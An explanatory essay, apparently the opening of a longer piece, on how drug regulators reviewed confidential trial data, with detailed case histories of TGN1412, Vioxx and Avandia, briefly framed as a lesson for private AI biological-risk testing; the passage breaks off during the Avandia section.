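# Drug safety failures under confidential regulatory review, and what they imply for AI biological-risk assessments

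## How drug regulators review confidential trial data

Drug regulators are the government agencies that decide whether a company may give a new medicine to people, and later whether it may sell it. They include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain and the Agence nationale de sécurité du médicament (ANSM) in France. The company behind a drug, called its sponsor, runs or pays for the trials and sends the results to the regulator in confidence, so the public does not see most of the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go further.

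Regulators decide at least twice whether a new drug can proceed, and the term pre-market review covers both decisions. The sponsor first asks to start a first-in-human trial, in which a few people, usually healthy volunteers, take rising doses of the drug. This trial begins Phase I, which looks for basic toxicity. Phases II and III test in patients whether the drug works and is safe, and the sponsor then asks for permission to sell it.

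Four drugs that regulators cleared in one of these decisions later became notorious. The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia) for sale in 1999. Rofecoxib caused heart attacks, and experts argued for years about whether rosiglitazone did too. The antibody TGN1412 put six volunteers into intensive care in London in 2006, and BIA 10-2474 killed a volunteer in Rennes, France, in 2016.

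AI companies now test their models, largely in private, for the help a model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon, and they publish a selection of the results. Drug regulators had much more to go on than readers of those results do, including legal powers to demand data and staff to reanalyse it, so the regulators' mistakes are worth knowing in detail.

Regulators have failed to catch or act on drug harms for several reasons. Sometimes the evidence of harm was not in the file, because nobody had run the study that would have revealed it or because the sponsor had left something out. Sometimes the evidence was in the file and reviewers misread it. Sometimes agency staff saw the problem, but the agency acted late or not at all. One drug can involve more than one of these failures, and they call for different remedies. Opening the file to outsiders might catch a misreading,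 but it would do nothing about a study that nobody ran, and little when a reviewer's superiors have already read the warning.

### Permission for a first trial in people

In the United States the sponsor files an investigational new drug application, or IND. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IND content and format* (2011) lists its contents: the trial protocol, manufacturing details, pharmacology and toxicology from animals and laboratory tests, any earlier experience in people, and normally an investigator's brochure, which summarizes this information for the doctors running the trial. Much of the application is summary, because the sponsor must supply full data tables only for the toxicology studies it mainly relies on to show that the trial is safe. The sponsor also makes the first safety judgment, and the application must name the people who concluded that the trial was reasonably safe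 to begin.

Under the rules that follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency use of an investigational new drug* (2001), a trial may start thirty days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency issues a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends the trial. The FDA can issue a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are not qualified, if the brochure is "misleading, erroneous, or materially incomplete", or if the application does not contain enough information to assess the risk. Without a hold, the agency's comments are only advice, and the sponsor need not change the trial or reply. The FDA acknowledges in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that the process "gives reviewers little time to decide" whether a study should begin.

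British review in 2006 moved at a similar pace. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the MHRA had a valid application for TGN1412 on 23 December 2005, and its assessors' reports were dated 6, 23 and 24 January. Deer's Sunday Times investigation, *TGN1412 victims given drug ‘too quickly’* (2006), reports that the agency gave permission on 27 January and had set itself a target of 14 days for such decisions.

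An ethics committee reviewed the same trial in parallel. It asked how the researchers had calculated the volunteers' payment, wanted a clinical immunologist to review the toxicology report, and found the information sheet too technical. But the central office for British ethics committees had advised committees that they could generally rely on the MHRA to assess safety. This committee also had no statistician, though some of its members designed and analysed studies. The MHRA's assessors therefore had the main responsibility for judging safety, and they were reading a file that the sponsor's side had written.

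### Permission to sell

The marketing application is a much larger thing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Content and format of an application* (2001), the sponsor had to include reports of every investigation of the drug that it had sponsored, together with any other pertinent information it had obtained from any source, down to unpublished papers and sales experience abroad. The safety evidence came in layers:

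- an integrated summary of everything known about the drug's safety, broken down by sex, age and race;
- tables with data on each patient in the controlled trials;
- the individual case report form, the record of one patient's course through a trial, for everyone who died or who dropped out because of an adverse event, whether or not anyone blamed the drug.

The sponsor also had to update the safety information four months after filing and whenever the FDA asked. Reviewers could demand more forms or tables, and a sponsor that took longer than thirty days to supply them risked a longer review. The FDA could refuse approval if the results showed the drug was unsafe or if the sponsor had not tested its safety adequately. The current rule, the eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, still requires the patient tables and case report forms.

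These powers were strong, but they did not give the FDA all the data. Sponsors did not routinely have to send patient data from uncontrolled studies beyond the safety tables, and they could agree with the FDA in advance to leave out tables that both thought irrelevant. For a trial still in progress, a sponsor might submit just a protocol and a brief note on its status. Carpenter and Ezell add that a regulator follows the trials at roughly the same time as the firm but less precisely, and that a sponsor can have access to parts of its Phase III records that the regulator lacks. Reviewers could ask for a missing item only if something in the file made them suspect it existed.

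The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that the FDA's leverage peaks just before approval, when the company cannot sell without its consent, and drops significantly once the drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell put more weight on the leverage that remains after approval. Regulators can order label changes, require further trials and remove a drug from sale, and a firm with other compounds in development has good reason to stay on good terms with them. Both accounts seem correct but incomplete. After approval, the agency can no longer simply withhold consent and must act against a drug that doctors already prescribe. A risk that emerges only then gets a slower response, even when the evidence is just as good.

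### What outsiders could see

In 1999 outsiders could see very little of a pending American drug application. The FDA's *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an application*, in the 2001 edition of rules dating from 1985, barred the agency from releasing any data before approval. The commissioner could make one exception, a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data for public discussion of a specific issue, for example at an open advisory committee meeting. First-in-human trials were even more confidential, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND*, the agency would not disclose that an application existed unless its existence was already public.

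Once the FDA approved a drug, outsiders could get the trial protocols (unless the sponsor showed that they were trade secrets), adverse reaction reports without names, the correspondence between agency and company, and a summary of the safety and effectiveness data. The sponsor could draft that summary, which the FDA would review and could revise. The full study reports stayed closed until the sponsor gave up on the application, the FDA issued a final rejection or withdrew its approval, the agency determined that the product was not legally a "new drug", or a generic copy could lawfully go on sale. In each case, the data seem to have lost most of their commercial value by then. For a successful drug under patent, outsiders could expect to wait years for these reports, and in the meantime they had the FDA's summary and whatever the sponsor's researchers had published in journals.

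Britain had a freedom of information law in 2006, and journalists and statisticians used it, but the MHRA cut paragraphs from the documents it released on TGN1412. Deer reports that the Sunday Times and Channel 4 had to appeal before it emerged that the application had not included data from test-tube experiments on human cells. One specialist was "pretty astonished" at the omission, although Deer also writes that the missing data were unlikely to have predicted the disaster, and the MHRA denied overlooking any warning signs. *L'accident de Londres*, by the French ethics committee CPP Sud-Méditerranée II, soon listed the trial protocol and the investigator's brochure among its sources. The central documents therefore did come out, but only after six men had been in intensive care. As far as the Royal Statistical Society could establish, nobody explicitly told the volunteers before the trial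 that only two of every eight would get the placebo.

In 2016, first-in-human trials could still be kept from public view. The European Union had run a public register of trials since 2011, but it left out Phase I trials that enrolled only adults, so the French trial of BIA 10-2474 could not be looked up there. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014) kept the old wording about not disclosing that an investigational new drug application exists. Marketing applications have also remained protected. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025), from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, still lists the bar on releasing data before approval among the legal barriers to disclosure.

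### How much a trial can reveal

Even full access to a file is of limited use if the trials in it are too small. The sponsor's side planned the TGN1412 trial for 32 people in groups of eight, with six on the drug and two on placebo. It told the ethics committee that the total was "not based on a formal statistical assessment". The Royal Statistical Society describes such numbers as custom and practice.

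Suppose six people take a new drug and none is harmed. If the true risk to each person is *p*, the chance that all six escape harm is (1 − *p*)⁶. The largest risk still reasonably compatible with this result, called the 95% upper bound, is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. A drug that seriously injured one person in three would leave all six unharmed about 9% of the time. With 300 unharmed people, the bound falls to about 1%, but a drug with a risk below that bound could still injure thousands of people if a million took it.

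The results from the six volunteers add to animal and laboratory findings, which sponsors use to choose the first dose. For instance, they may base it on the highest dose that did no detected harm in animals (the NOAEL) or the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people (the MABEL). But if that reasoning is wrong, finding no harm in the first group is weak evidence that the next dose will be safe.

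Heart attacks pose a different difficulty, because patients also have them without the drug. Carpenter and Ezell are probably right that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, but when an event is common, the harm shows up only as a difference in rates. The usual measure is the relative risk, which is the rate in the group taking the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. If 10 of 1,000 patients on a drug have a heart attack and 5 of 1,000 on placebo do, the relative risk is 2. With only 15 events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.8. A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, and a method that produces 95% intervals will capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. These data are therefore consistent with a drug that prevents some heart attacks and with one that multiplies them by five.

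How large would the trial have to be? The answer depends on statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Take an event that strikes 0.5% of untreated patients and a drug that doubles it to 1%. With the conventional 5% threshold for significance and 80% power, the standard formula for the number of people in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99] ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)²

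where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. The result is roughly 4,700 in each group, or more than 9,000 patients, to observe something like 47 events against 23. With 500 in each group the power drops to about 15%, so a trial of that size would usually find no significant difference even though the drug was doubling the risk. Sponsors can often show that a drug relieves pain or lowers blood sugar with far fewer than 9,000 patients, and they size their trials accordingly.

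Analysts can get around this by pooling trials. They compare drug and control within each trial, so that patients in one trial never serve as controls for another, then average the results, giving more weight to the more informative trials. Five trials identical to the one above, each with 10 events against 5, would still give a relative risk of 2, but the interval would narrow to between 1.2 and 3.2, making chance an unlikely explanation.

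The weak point of a pooled analysis is the choice of trials. Trials may use different comparators, last for different lengths of time, or record heart attacks with different degrees of care, and pooling them then produces a narrow confidence interval around an estimate that may be wrong. A regulator can check for these differences because it holds the patient tables and can ask for the case report forms. An outside researcher in 1999 had only published totals and an official summary, and often could not tell whether two trials had counted the same thing.

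## Rofecoxib (Vioxx): heart attacks attributed to the comparator, 1999 to 2005

The American company Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 to 30 September 2004. The drug relieved arthritis pain about as well as older painkillers and caused fewer bleeding ulcers, but it gave some patients heart attacks. Thirteen months after approving it, the FDA had the results of an 8,000-patient trial in which people on rofecoxib had far more heart attacks than people on another painkiller, naproxen. A medical journal printed the main results five months later, so secrecy explains only part of the delay that followed. Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and that rofecoxib had not caused any. The trial had no placebo group, so on its own it could not show whether Merck was right.

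### Why the drug might promote clotting

Rofecoxib is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), like ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin. These drugs block cyclooxygenase (COX), an enzyme the body uses to make several hormone-like substances. One form, COX-1, is always active in the stomach lining, where it helps prevent ulcers, and in platelets, the blood cells that clump together to form clots. The other, COX-2, appears mainly in inflamed tissue. Older NSAIDs block both forms, so they relieve pain but also cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and barely affects COX-1, so Merck hoped it would relieve pain without harming the stomach.

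Clotting depends partly on the balance between thromboxane and prostacyclin, which are both made by COX enzymes. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes them clump and narrows blood vessels. Prostacyclin has the opposite effects. According to Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), written after the withdrawal, nobody had suggested that a selective COX-2 drug might promote clotting when the main trials began in June 1995. Several months before the trials finished, researchers found that rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib (Celebrex), lowered the amount of a prostacyclin breakdown product in urine. COX-2 therefore seemed to make much of the body's prostacyclin. A drug that blocked only COX-2 would reduce prostacyclin but not thromboxane, which could make clots more likely.

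Merck included this urine study in the marketing application it sent to the FDA in November 1998, so the agency had the theory six months before it approved the drug. Merck's briefing for a 2001 committee, *VIOXX Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)* (2001), also acknowledges that a selective inhibitor might in theory promote clotting.

The theory may still be incomplete. Rofecoxib also raises blood pressure, by 2 to 4 mm Hg on average at the 25 mg dose. And if the lack of thromboxane suppression were the whole problem, low-dose aspirin should correct it. Two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), noted in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* that several studies had looked for that effect and not found it.

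### The trials behind the approval

The heart data in the 1998 application came from eight trials with about 5,400 osteoarthritis patients, who took rofecoxib, a placebo, or one of three older NSAIDs (ibuprofen, diclofenac and nabumetone). Clotting events such as heart attacks and strokes were about as common on rofecoxib as on the older drugs (relative risk 0.92). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the data could not rule out a two-thirds increase in risk. Merck acknowledges that the comparison with placebo was "somewhat limited".

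The FDA statistician Li, in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, later described what appear to be the same eight trials. Three lasted six weeks, two lasted six months and three lasted more than a year. Only the two six-month trials used the 50 mg dose. Li concluded that the pooled ulcer result could not be interpreted, because it depended on the mixture of doses, durations and comparators. That objection applies equally to the pooled heart attack result. Karha and Topol (2004), cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic, add in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* that the patients were at low risk of heart disease, which kept the number of events small.

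Merck also counted the two kinds of harm differently. For ulcers and bleeds, the outcome on which it hoped to make a claim, an outside panel of experts judged every suspected case by criteria set in advance, without knowing which drug the patient had taken. For heart events, Merck relied on what the doctors running the trials reported. In the second half of 1998 it set up expert panels for heart, brain and other vascular events, but only for future trials.

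The trade newsletter Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* reports that the FDA's reviewers found too few cardiovascular events, and too many different doses and treatment lengths, to reach firm conclusions, and that they said more studies were needed. An advisory committee of outside experts judged that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks, and the FDA approved it in May 1999.

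David Graham, a drug-safety scientist at the FDA, later made a stronger accusation at the hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). He said that a Merck trial called 090, done before approval, had found a nearly sevenfold increase in heart attacks at a low dose. The timing is doubtful, because Merck classes 090 as a postmarketing study and Li lists it among the reports Merck submitted in 2000. Li also considered the trial too short to assess heart safety, and a sevenfold ratio in such a trial probably rests on a few events.

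### VIGOR

Merck ran its largest rofecoxib trial, VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), because it wanted the FDA to remove the standard warning about ulcers and bleeding from the drug's label. The trial began in January 1999, before the drug was approved, and ended in March 2000. Merck randomly assigned 4,047 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to 50 mg of rofecoxib a day and 4,029 to 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. The rofecoxib dose was twice the highest approved for long-term use, which made the trial a harsh test of the drug's effect on the stomach. Patients could not take aspirin, because it also injures the stomach and would have blurred the comparison.

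The trial's length depended on gastrointestinal events, because it could stop only after at least 120 patients had had a confirmed ulcer, perforation or bleed, including 40 with a complicated one. Half the patients took part for nine months or less.

As Merck had hoped, fewer patients had confirmed stomach events on rofecoxib (56) than on naproxen (121), a relative risk of 0.46. But the expert panels confirmed clotting events in 45 patients on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.38 (confidence interval 1.39 to 4.00).

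Patients on rofecoxib had 0.59 complicated stomach events per 100 patient-years (100 people treated for a year, or 200 for six months), compared with 1.37 on naproxen, a reduction of about 0.8. They had 1.67 serious clotting events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.70 on naproxen, an increase of about 1.0. The Pink Sheet reported that at the FDA's advisory meeting in February 2001, the cardiologist Steven Nissen questioned whether the benefit to the stomach exceeded the harm to the heart.

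Li also counted every cardiovascular event that the trial doctors had called serious, whether or not the panels had confirmed a clot. Such events occurred in 111 patients on rofecoxib and 50 on naproxen, and Li wrote of "clear evidence" that the risk was higher on rofecoxib. High blood pressure led 28 rofecoxib patients and 6 naproxen patients to leave the trial. Karha and Topol appear to use Li's broader count when they cite a gap of about 1.5 percentage points between the groups. They wrongly say that VIGOR had no procedure for classifying heart events, since both Li and Merck describe one.

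Heart attacks accounted for most of the difference. Karha and Topol give rates of 0.5% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen, which works out at about 20 patients against 4. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000 with 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib, a rate of 0.4%. The FDA had learned of the other three in October. Berman points out in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the article gave the risk of ulcers on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to rofecoxib, which was 0.2. A hurried reader could miss that this meant nearly five times as many heart attacks on the new drug. The journal's editors later published an "expression of concern" about the article.

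### Could naproxen explain the difference?

Some laboratory evidence supported Merck's explanation. At the VIGOR dose, naproxen suppressed platelet clumping almost completely from one dose to the next, as aspirin does, while diclofenac had a weaker effect and ibuprofen's wore off between doses. Naproxen also lengthened bleeding time by about 79%, within the range for aspirin. Merck could therefore reasonably suspect that naproxen protected the heart a little, but it was much harder to believe that the effect was large enough to explain the difference in heart attacks.

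If rofecoxib had no effect on clotting events, naproxen would have to prevent 58% of them (1 − 1/2.38) to explain the gap in VIGOR. It would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks, of which there were 4 on naproxen and 20 on rofecoxib. Aspirin prevents roughly a quarter of heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths in patients at high risk, and a drug that resembles aspirin in the laboratory should have an effect of about that size. If naproxen also prevented a quarter of clotting events, rofecoxib would still have multiplied the risk by about 1.8 (2.38 × 0.75).

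Merck could cite a precedent for a larger effect. In a trial of 464 patients treated for a heart attack, the NSAID flurbiprofen cut further heart attacks by 71%. But the trial was small, tested a different drug, and enrolled patients whose arteries had just been blocked. Merck's other example, indobufen, had about the same effect as aspirin.

If rofecoxib were harmless to the heart, the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.39, would require naproxen to prevent only 28% of clotting events. VIGOR by itself therefore did not rule out the possibility that naproxen protected the heart as aspirin does and rofecoxib did no harm. But that explanation required chance to have greatly exaggerated the difference between the drugs. Shari Targum, a medical officer who reviewed the heart data for the FDA, objected that no prospective placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's theory. She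 also concluded that naproxen was the better drug for the heart whichever explanation was right.

Merck's better evidence came from two trials then under way in elderly people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild memory problems, in which about 2,000 patients took either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo. By September 2000 the relative risk of clotting events in these trials was 0.85, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.35. That counted against a doubling of risk, at least at this dose. But VIGOR differed from these trials in dose, disease treated and comparator, and any of the three might have explained the conflict. Merck found no effect of dose in its pooled trials, though it admitted that there were few events.

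### What the FDA knew, and when

The agency received the evidence in stages:

- **November 1998:** Merck's application, with the urine study and the eight osteoarthritis trials. Approval followed in May 1999.
- **June 2000:** the VIGOR results, which Merck had first seen in March, and an early look at the Alzheimer's trials.
- **October 2000:** the three further heart attacks in VIGOR.
- **February 2001:** Targum's memo, dated the 1st, and a meeting of the advisory committee on the 8th.
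- **July 2001:** an updated pooled analysis from Merck.
- **11 April 2002:** a new label that described the VIGOR heart results.

The new label came 22 months after the VIGOR results. It advised caution in patients with heart disease caused by narrowed arteries, but described the significance of the VIGOR heart findings as "unknown" and did not include them in the "Warnings" section. According to Graham, the new label did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

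The FDA's reviewers had read the data correctly by early 2001, and the committee had voted to tell doctors about the risk. But the drug was already on sale, so the agency had to negotiate the wording with Merck, and the delay benefited the company. Congressman Henry Waxman's staff reviewed more than 20,000 pages of Merck documents, and *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005) reported that Merck had told its sales representatives not to bring up VIGOR with doctors. The representatives showed doctors a card that made rofecoxib look 8 to 11 times safer than other anti-inflammatory drugs. The card omitted VIGOR and used data that the FDA considered unsuitable for judging safety.

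### Why nobody ran a trial to measure heart risk

Before 1999 the FDA did not usually ask for a large comparative safety database before approving a drug. At the February 2001 meeting, FDA medical officer Lawrence Goldkind said that requiring one would be a marked change from past practice, according to the Pink Sheet. Merck had sized the Vioxx approval trials to show pain relief.

After VIGOR, there was a clear need for a trial dedicated to rofecoxib's heart risk, and Merck considered two designs. One would compare rofecoxib with an older NSAID in arthritis patients. The other would test it in patients with acute coronary syndrome, whose heart arteries have suddenly narrowed or closed. Merck rejected the acute coronary syndrome trial and did not proceed with the arthritis trial. Like VIGOR, a comparison with another NSAID could not have shown the other drug's effect on the heart. A long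 placebo-controlled trial in arthritis patients would have left people in pain.

Merck chose to combine heart data from three placebo-controlled trials that it had designed to test whether the drug prevented colon polyps, the return of colon cancer, and prostate cancer. The trials were to include more than 25,000 patients in total. But Merck finalized the plan only in October 2002, and the prostate trial did not begin until 2003. Merck discussed the plan with the FDA, which did not insist on anything quicker. Topol and two other colleagues had publicly called in 2001 for a trial dedicated to heart risk, and Karha and Topol blame the FDA for waiting passively for more data.

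Reports from doctors could not have filled the gap because, as Jenkins and Seligman note, they cannot reveal a small increase in an event as common as a heart attack.

### The Alzheimer's trials and APPROVe

The Alzheimer's trials ended in 2003 with more confirmed clotting events than VIGOR had. The relative risk over the whole period was 1.01, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.53, which suggested no added risk from rofecoxib. But patients on rofecoxib had fewer clotting events than those on placebo in the first 18 months and more afterwards. Merck checked its pooled trials for a similar pattern, found none, and attributed the change to chance.

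Thirty-six patients on rofecoxib and 19 on placebo died during treatment or within 14 days of stopping it. Merck acknowledges that the excess was statistically significant but says that no particular cause of death stood out enough to suggest that the drug was responsible. Clotting in the heart and blood vessels caused 11 of the deaths on rofecoxib and 5 of those on placebo.

This way of counting can hide a harm, because a patient who feels ill on a drug, stops taking it and dies a month later is not counted. The usual safeguard is an intention-to-treat analysis, which follows everyone to the end of the trial and counts each death in the patient's originally assigned group. In 2008, Psaty and Kronmal used documents that emerged in lawsuits to argue that Merck's on-treatment count had understated the excess of deaths.

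In the polyp trial, APPROVe, about 2,600 people who had had colon polyps removed took 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo for up to three years. Heart attacks or strokes occurred in 3.5% of the rofecoxib group and 1.9% of the placebo group, so the drug roughly doubled the risk at half the VIGOR dose. A placebo does not protect the heart, so the comparator could not explain the difference. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004 because of these results.

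In APPROVe, event rates in the two groups did not visibly diverge until about 18 months, and Merck stressed that it had seen no increase in risk before then. In VIGOR they had diverged within one or two months. VIGOR's higher dose might explain the difference, as might some protection from naproxen. But APPROVe had too few events in its first 18 months to show that short-term use was safe. The similar late rise in the Alzheimer's trials now looks less like chance than it did in 2003, although nobody could have been sure then.

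The table lists the relative risks of clotting events from Merck's documents. The APPROVe figure is instead Jenkins and Seligman's approximate relative risk of serious cardiovascular events.

| Trials | Rofecoxib dose | Comparator | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight osteoarthritis trials, 1998 | 12.5 to 50 mg | Ibuprofen, diclofenac or nabumetone | 0.92 (0.50 to 1.67) |
| VIGOR, 2000 | 50 mg | Naproxen | 2.38 (1.39 to 4.00) |
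| Alzheimer's trials, September 2000 | 25 mg | Placebo | 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35) |
| Alzheimer's trials, final | 25 mg | Placebo | 1.01 (0.67 to 1.53) |
| APPROVe, 2004 | 25 mg | Placebo | About 2 |

### Was the risk visible by the end of 2000?

Peter Jüni and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in 2004 that the evidence linking rofecoxib to heart attacks was convincing by the end of 2000, nearly four years before the withdrawal. They used a cumulative meta-analysis, which pools trials in the order they finished and recalculates the combined result after each one, to show when the evidence first became convincing.

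Merck's case depends on separating the trials by comparator. Its pooled analysis of September 2000, which covered more than 28,000 patients, compared rofecoxib separately with naproxen, other NSAIDs and placebo. Only the naproxen comparison showed a difference. The final update, with data from more than 32,000 patients up to June 2003, showed the same pattern.

In a rough pooling of the figures in the table, weighted by precision, the osteoarthritis trials and the September 2000 Alzheimer's data give a relative risk of about 0.88 (interval 0.6 to 1.3). Adding VIGOR raises the estimate to about 1.2 (interval 0.9 to 1.6), which is not a clear signal. However, a gap as large as the one between VIGOR and the other trials would arise by chance only about 2 times in 1,000, so Merck had good grounds for not simply averaging all the results, at least for clotting events as a whole.

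Heart attacks alone give a different impression, because VIGOR's 20 against 4 is so lopsided. Much of the argument therefore depends on the choice of endpoint and trials, and Jüni and colleagues' conclusion seems to me too confident if it means that the 2000 data proved harm at ordinary doses. Even without proof, the FDA had enough evidence at that point to justify a prominent warning and a trial designed to find the answer. It had a plausible mechanism, a large randomized trial showing more than twice as many clotting events, and an innocent explanation that required naproxen to outperform aspirin.

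### How many people were harmed

Graham gave the Senate two estimates. The lower was nearly 28,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. It came from a study of patients at the health provider Kaiser Permanente, in which the risk on rofecoxib was 3.7 times that on celecoxib at high doses and 1.5 times at low doses. For the higher estimate, Graham applied the risks in VIGOR and APPROVe to everyone who had taken the drug, which gave 88,000 to 139,000 Americans harmed. He thought 30% to 40% of them had probably died. Eric Topol had put the number of heart attacks and strokes at up to 160,000.

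A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. American pharmacies dispensed more than 100 million prescriptions. If each lasted a month, patients took rofecoxib for about eight million years in total. VIGOR's excess of one clotting event per 100 patient-years would then mean about 80,000 extra events, and APPROVe's excess of roughly 0.5 would mean about 40,000.

Each step is open to dispute. VIGOR's figure is too high for most users if they took lower doses or if naproxen gave any protection. If the risk began only after 18 months of continuous use, people who took the drug for a few weeks at a time came to little harm, and the true total is much smaller. But patients outside the trials were probably older and sicker, and doubling the risk causes more heart attacks among people who already have heart disease. The Kaiser estimate may be too low because it used celecoxib as its baseline,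 and the FDA later concluded that celecoxib also raises the risk of heart attacks.

Merck dismissed the studies of medical records as flawed, and their results did vary. Karha and Topol list four that examined heart attacks or cardiac deaths, with relative risks from 1.0 to 3.15. Jenkins and Seligman found consistent evidence that the 50 mg dose carried about two to three times the risk, and weaker evidence of increased risk at 25 mg. The FDA was also divided internally. Senator Charles Grassley told the hearing that, according to news reports, the agency had called Graham a "maverick", and he quoted Graham's own supervisor calling the study "excellent". Tens of thousands of extra heart attacks is a reasonable estimate from this evidence, but nobody can be much more precise.

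### The FDA's view of the whole class in 2005

Pfizer, which made celecoxib and another selective COX-2 drug, valdecoxib (Bextra), argued that the danger was specific to rofecoxib, according to the Pink Sheet. However, Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, reports that the European Medicines Agency concluded in February 2005 that all selective COX-2 drugs raised the risk. That month the FDA's advisers met for three days and supported keeping the drugs on the market. A week later *The New York Times* found that ten of the voting members had recently consulted for the manufacturers, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA advisory committees recommend marketing COX 2 inhibitors black box warning*.

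In their memo of 6 April, Jenkins and Seligman went further than the Europeans. In a polyp trial, celecoxib had multiplied serious heart events by 2.5 at one dose and 3.4 at a higher one, although a nearly identical trial found almost no increase. Valdecoxib had roughly doubled them in patients recovering from heart bypass surgery. Jenkins and Seligman concluded that all three selective drugs on the American market were riskier than placebo. Large trials had also failed to find a clear difference between the selective drugs and either ibuprofen or diclofenac, two older NSAIDs, so at least some of the older drugs were probably harmful too. The officials recommended that every prescription NSAID carry a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, and that the agency ask Pfizer to withdraw valdecoxib, which also caused severe skin reactions. They left open the possibility of rofecoxib returning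 to the market if Merck applied.

The memo also cited evidence against the naproxen explanation. An Alzheimer's prevention trial sponsored by the National Institutes of Health had compared naproxen with celecoxib and placebo. In its preliminary results, the naproxen group had the most heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Another large trial, of the selective drug lumiracoxib, found nearly identical event rates on naproxen and ibuprofen (0.76 and 0.74 per 100 patient-years). Jenkins and Seligman thought naproxen might still be somewhat safer than the selective drugs, but they would not assume it was as safe as a placebo.

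That conclusion weakens the reassurance Merck and the FDA had taken from the 1998 application, in which patients on rofecoxib had no more clotting events than patients on ibuprofen, diclofenac or nabumetone. If those older drugs were causing heart attacks, rofecoxib could match them and still be dangerous.

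## Rosiglitazone (Avandia): a disputed heart risk spread over many small trials, 1999 to 2020

Rofecoxib's danger appeared in one trial of 8,000 people, but the evidence on whether rosiglitazone harmed the heart was spread over dozens of small trials that its maker had run to show that the drug lowered blood sugar. Most lasted about six months, and many recorded no heart attacks. Researchers who combined the trials disagreed about the risk, and still disagreed two decades after the drug was approved.

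GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold rosiglitazone as Avandia for type 2 diabetes, and sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006. A million Americans were taking it the following year, according to the *Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2007).

### Approval on blood sugar

Rosiglitazone makes the body respond better to insulin by activating PPAR-gamma, a receptor that switches dozens of genes on or off. The FDA approved it because it lowered blood glucose and glycated haemoglobin, a blood marker of average glucose over the previous few months. These are surrogate endpoints, laboratory results used in place of the outcomes patients care about, such as blindness, kidney failure and heart attacks.

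Nissen and Wolski (2007) explain in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* that lowering blood sugar reliably reduces damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes and kidneys, but has had unpredictable effects on the large vessels that supply the heart and brain. Blood sugar is therefore a good surrogate for small-vessel damage but a poor one for cardiovascular disease, which causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes.

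A surrogate measure can be misleading when a drug also affects the outcome by another route. Suppose that lower blood sugar prevents 5% of heart attacks, while the drug's other effects raise the risk by 20%. The net relative risk is 0.95 × 1.20 = 1.14, a 14% increase, but the drug would look successful in a trial that measured only blood sugar.

Rosiglitazone had several such effects. According to its label, LDL cholesterol, the kind associated with heart disease, rose 18.6% compared with placebo in patients on the higher dose for 26 weeks. The drug made some patients retain fluid, which could bring on heart failure, a condition in which the heart cannot pump enough blood. It also slightly lowered haemoglobin, which carries oxygen.

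The approval trials were too small to show the combined result of these effects. The five trials that Nissen and Wolski took from the FDA's 1999 advisory committee papers had 1,967 patients on rosiglitazone and 793 on other treatments. Patients on rosiglitazone had more heart complications, but there were too few complications to support a firm conclusion. If 0.5% of untreated patients would have a heart attack during such a trial and the drug raised that risk by 43%, the five trials together had about a 10% chance of showing a significant difference. A trial would need about 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

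### Warnings before 2006

In 1999, John Buse, a diabetes specialist at the University of North Carolina, argued at conferences and in letters to the FDA that rosiglitazone might harm the heart. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), company executives called him a "renegade", complained to his superiors and threatened to sue. Tachi Yamada, the company's head of research, telephoned the university. He denied trying to intimidate Buse and said he had wanted to know whether Buse was working for a competitor.

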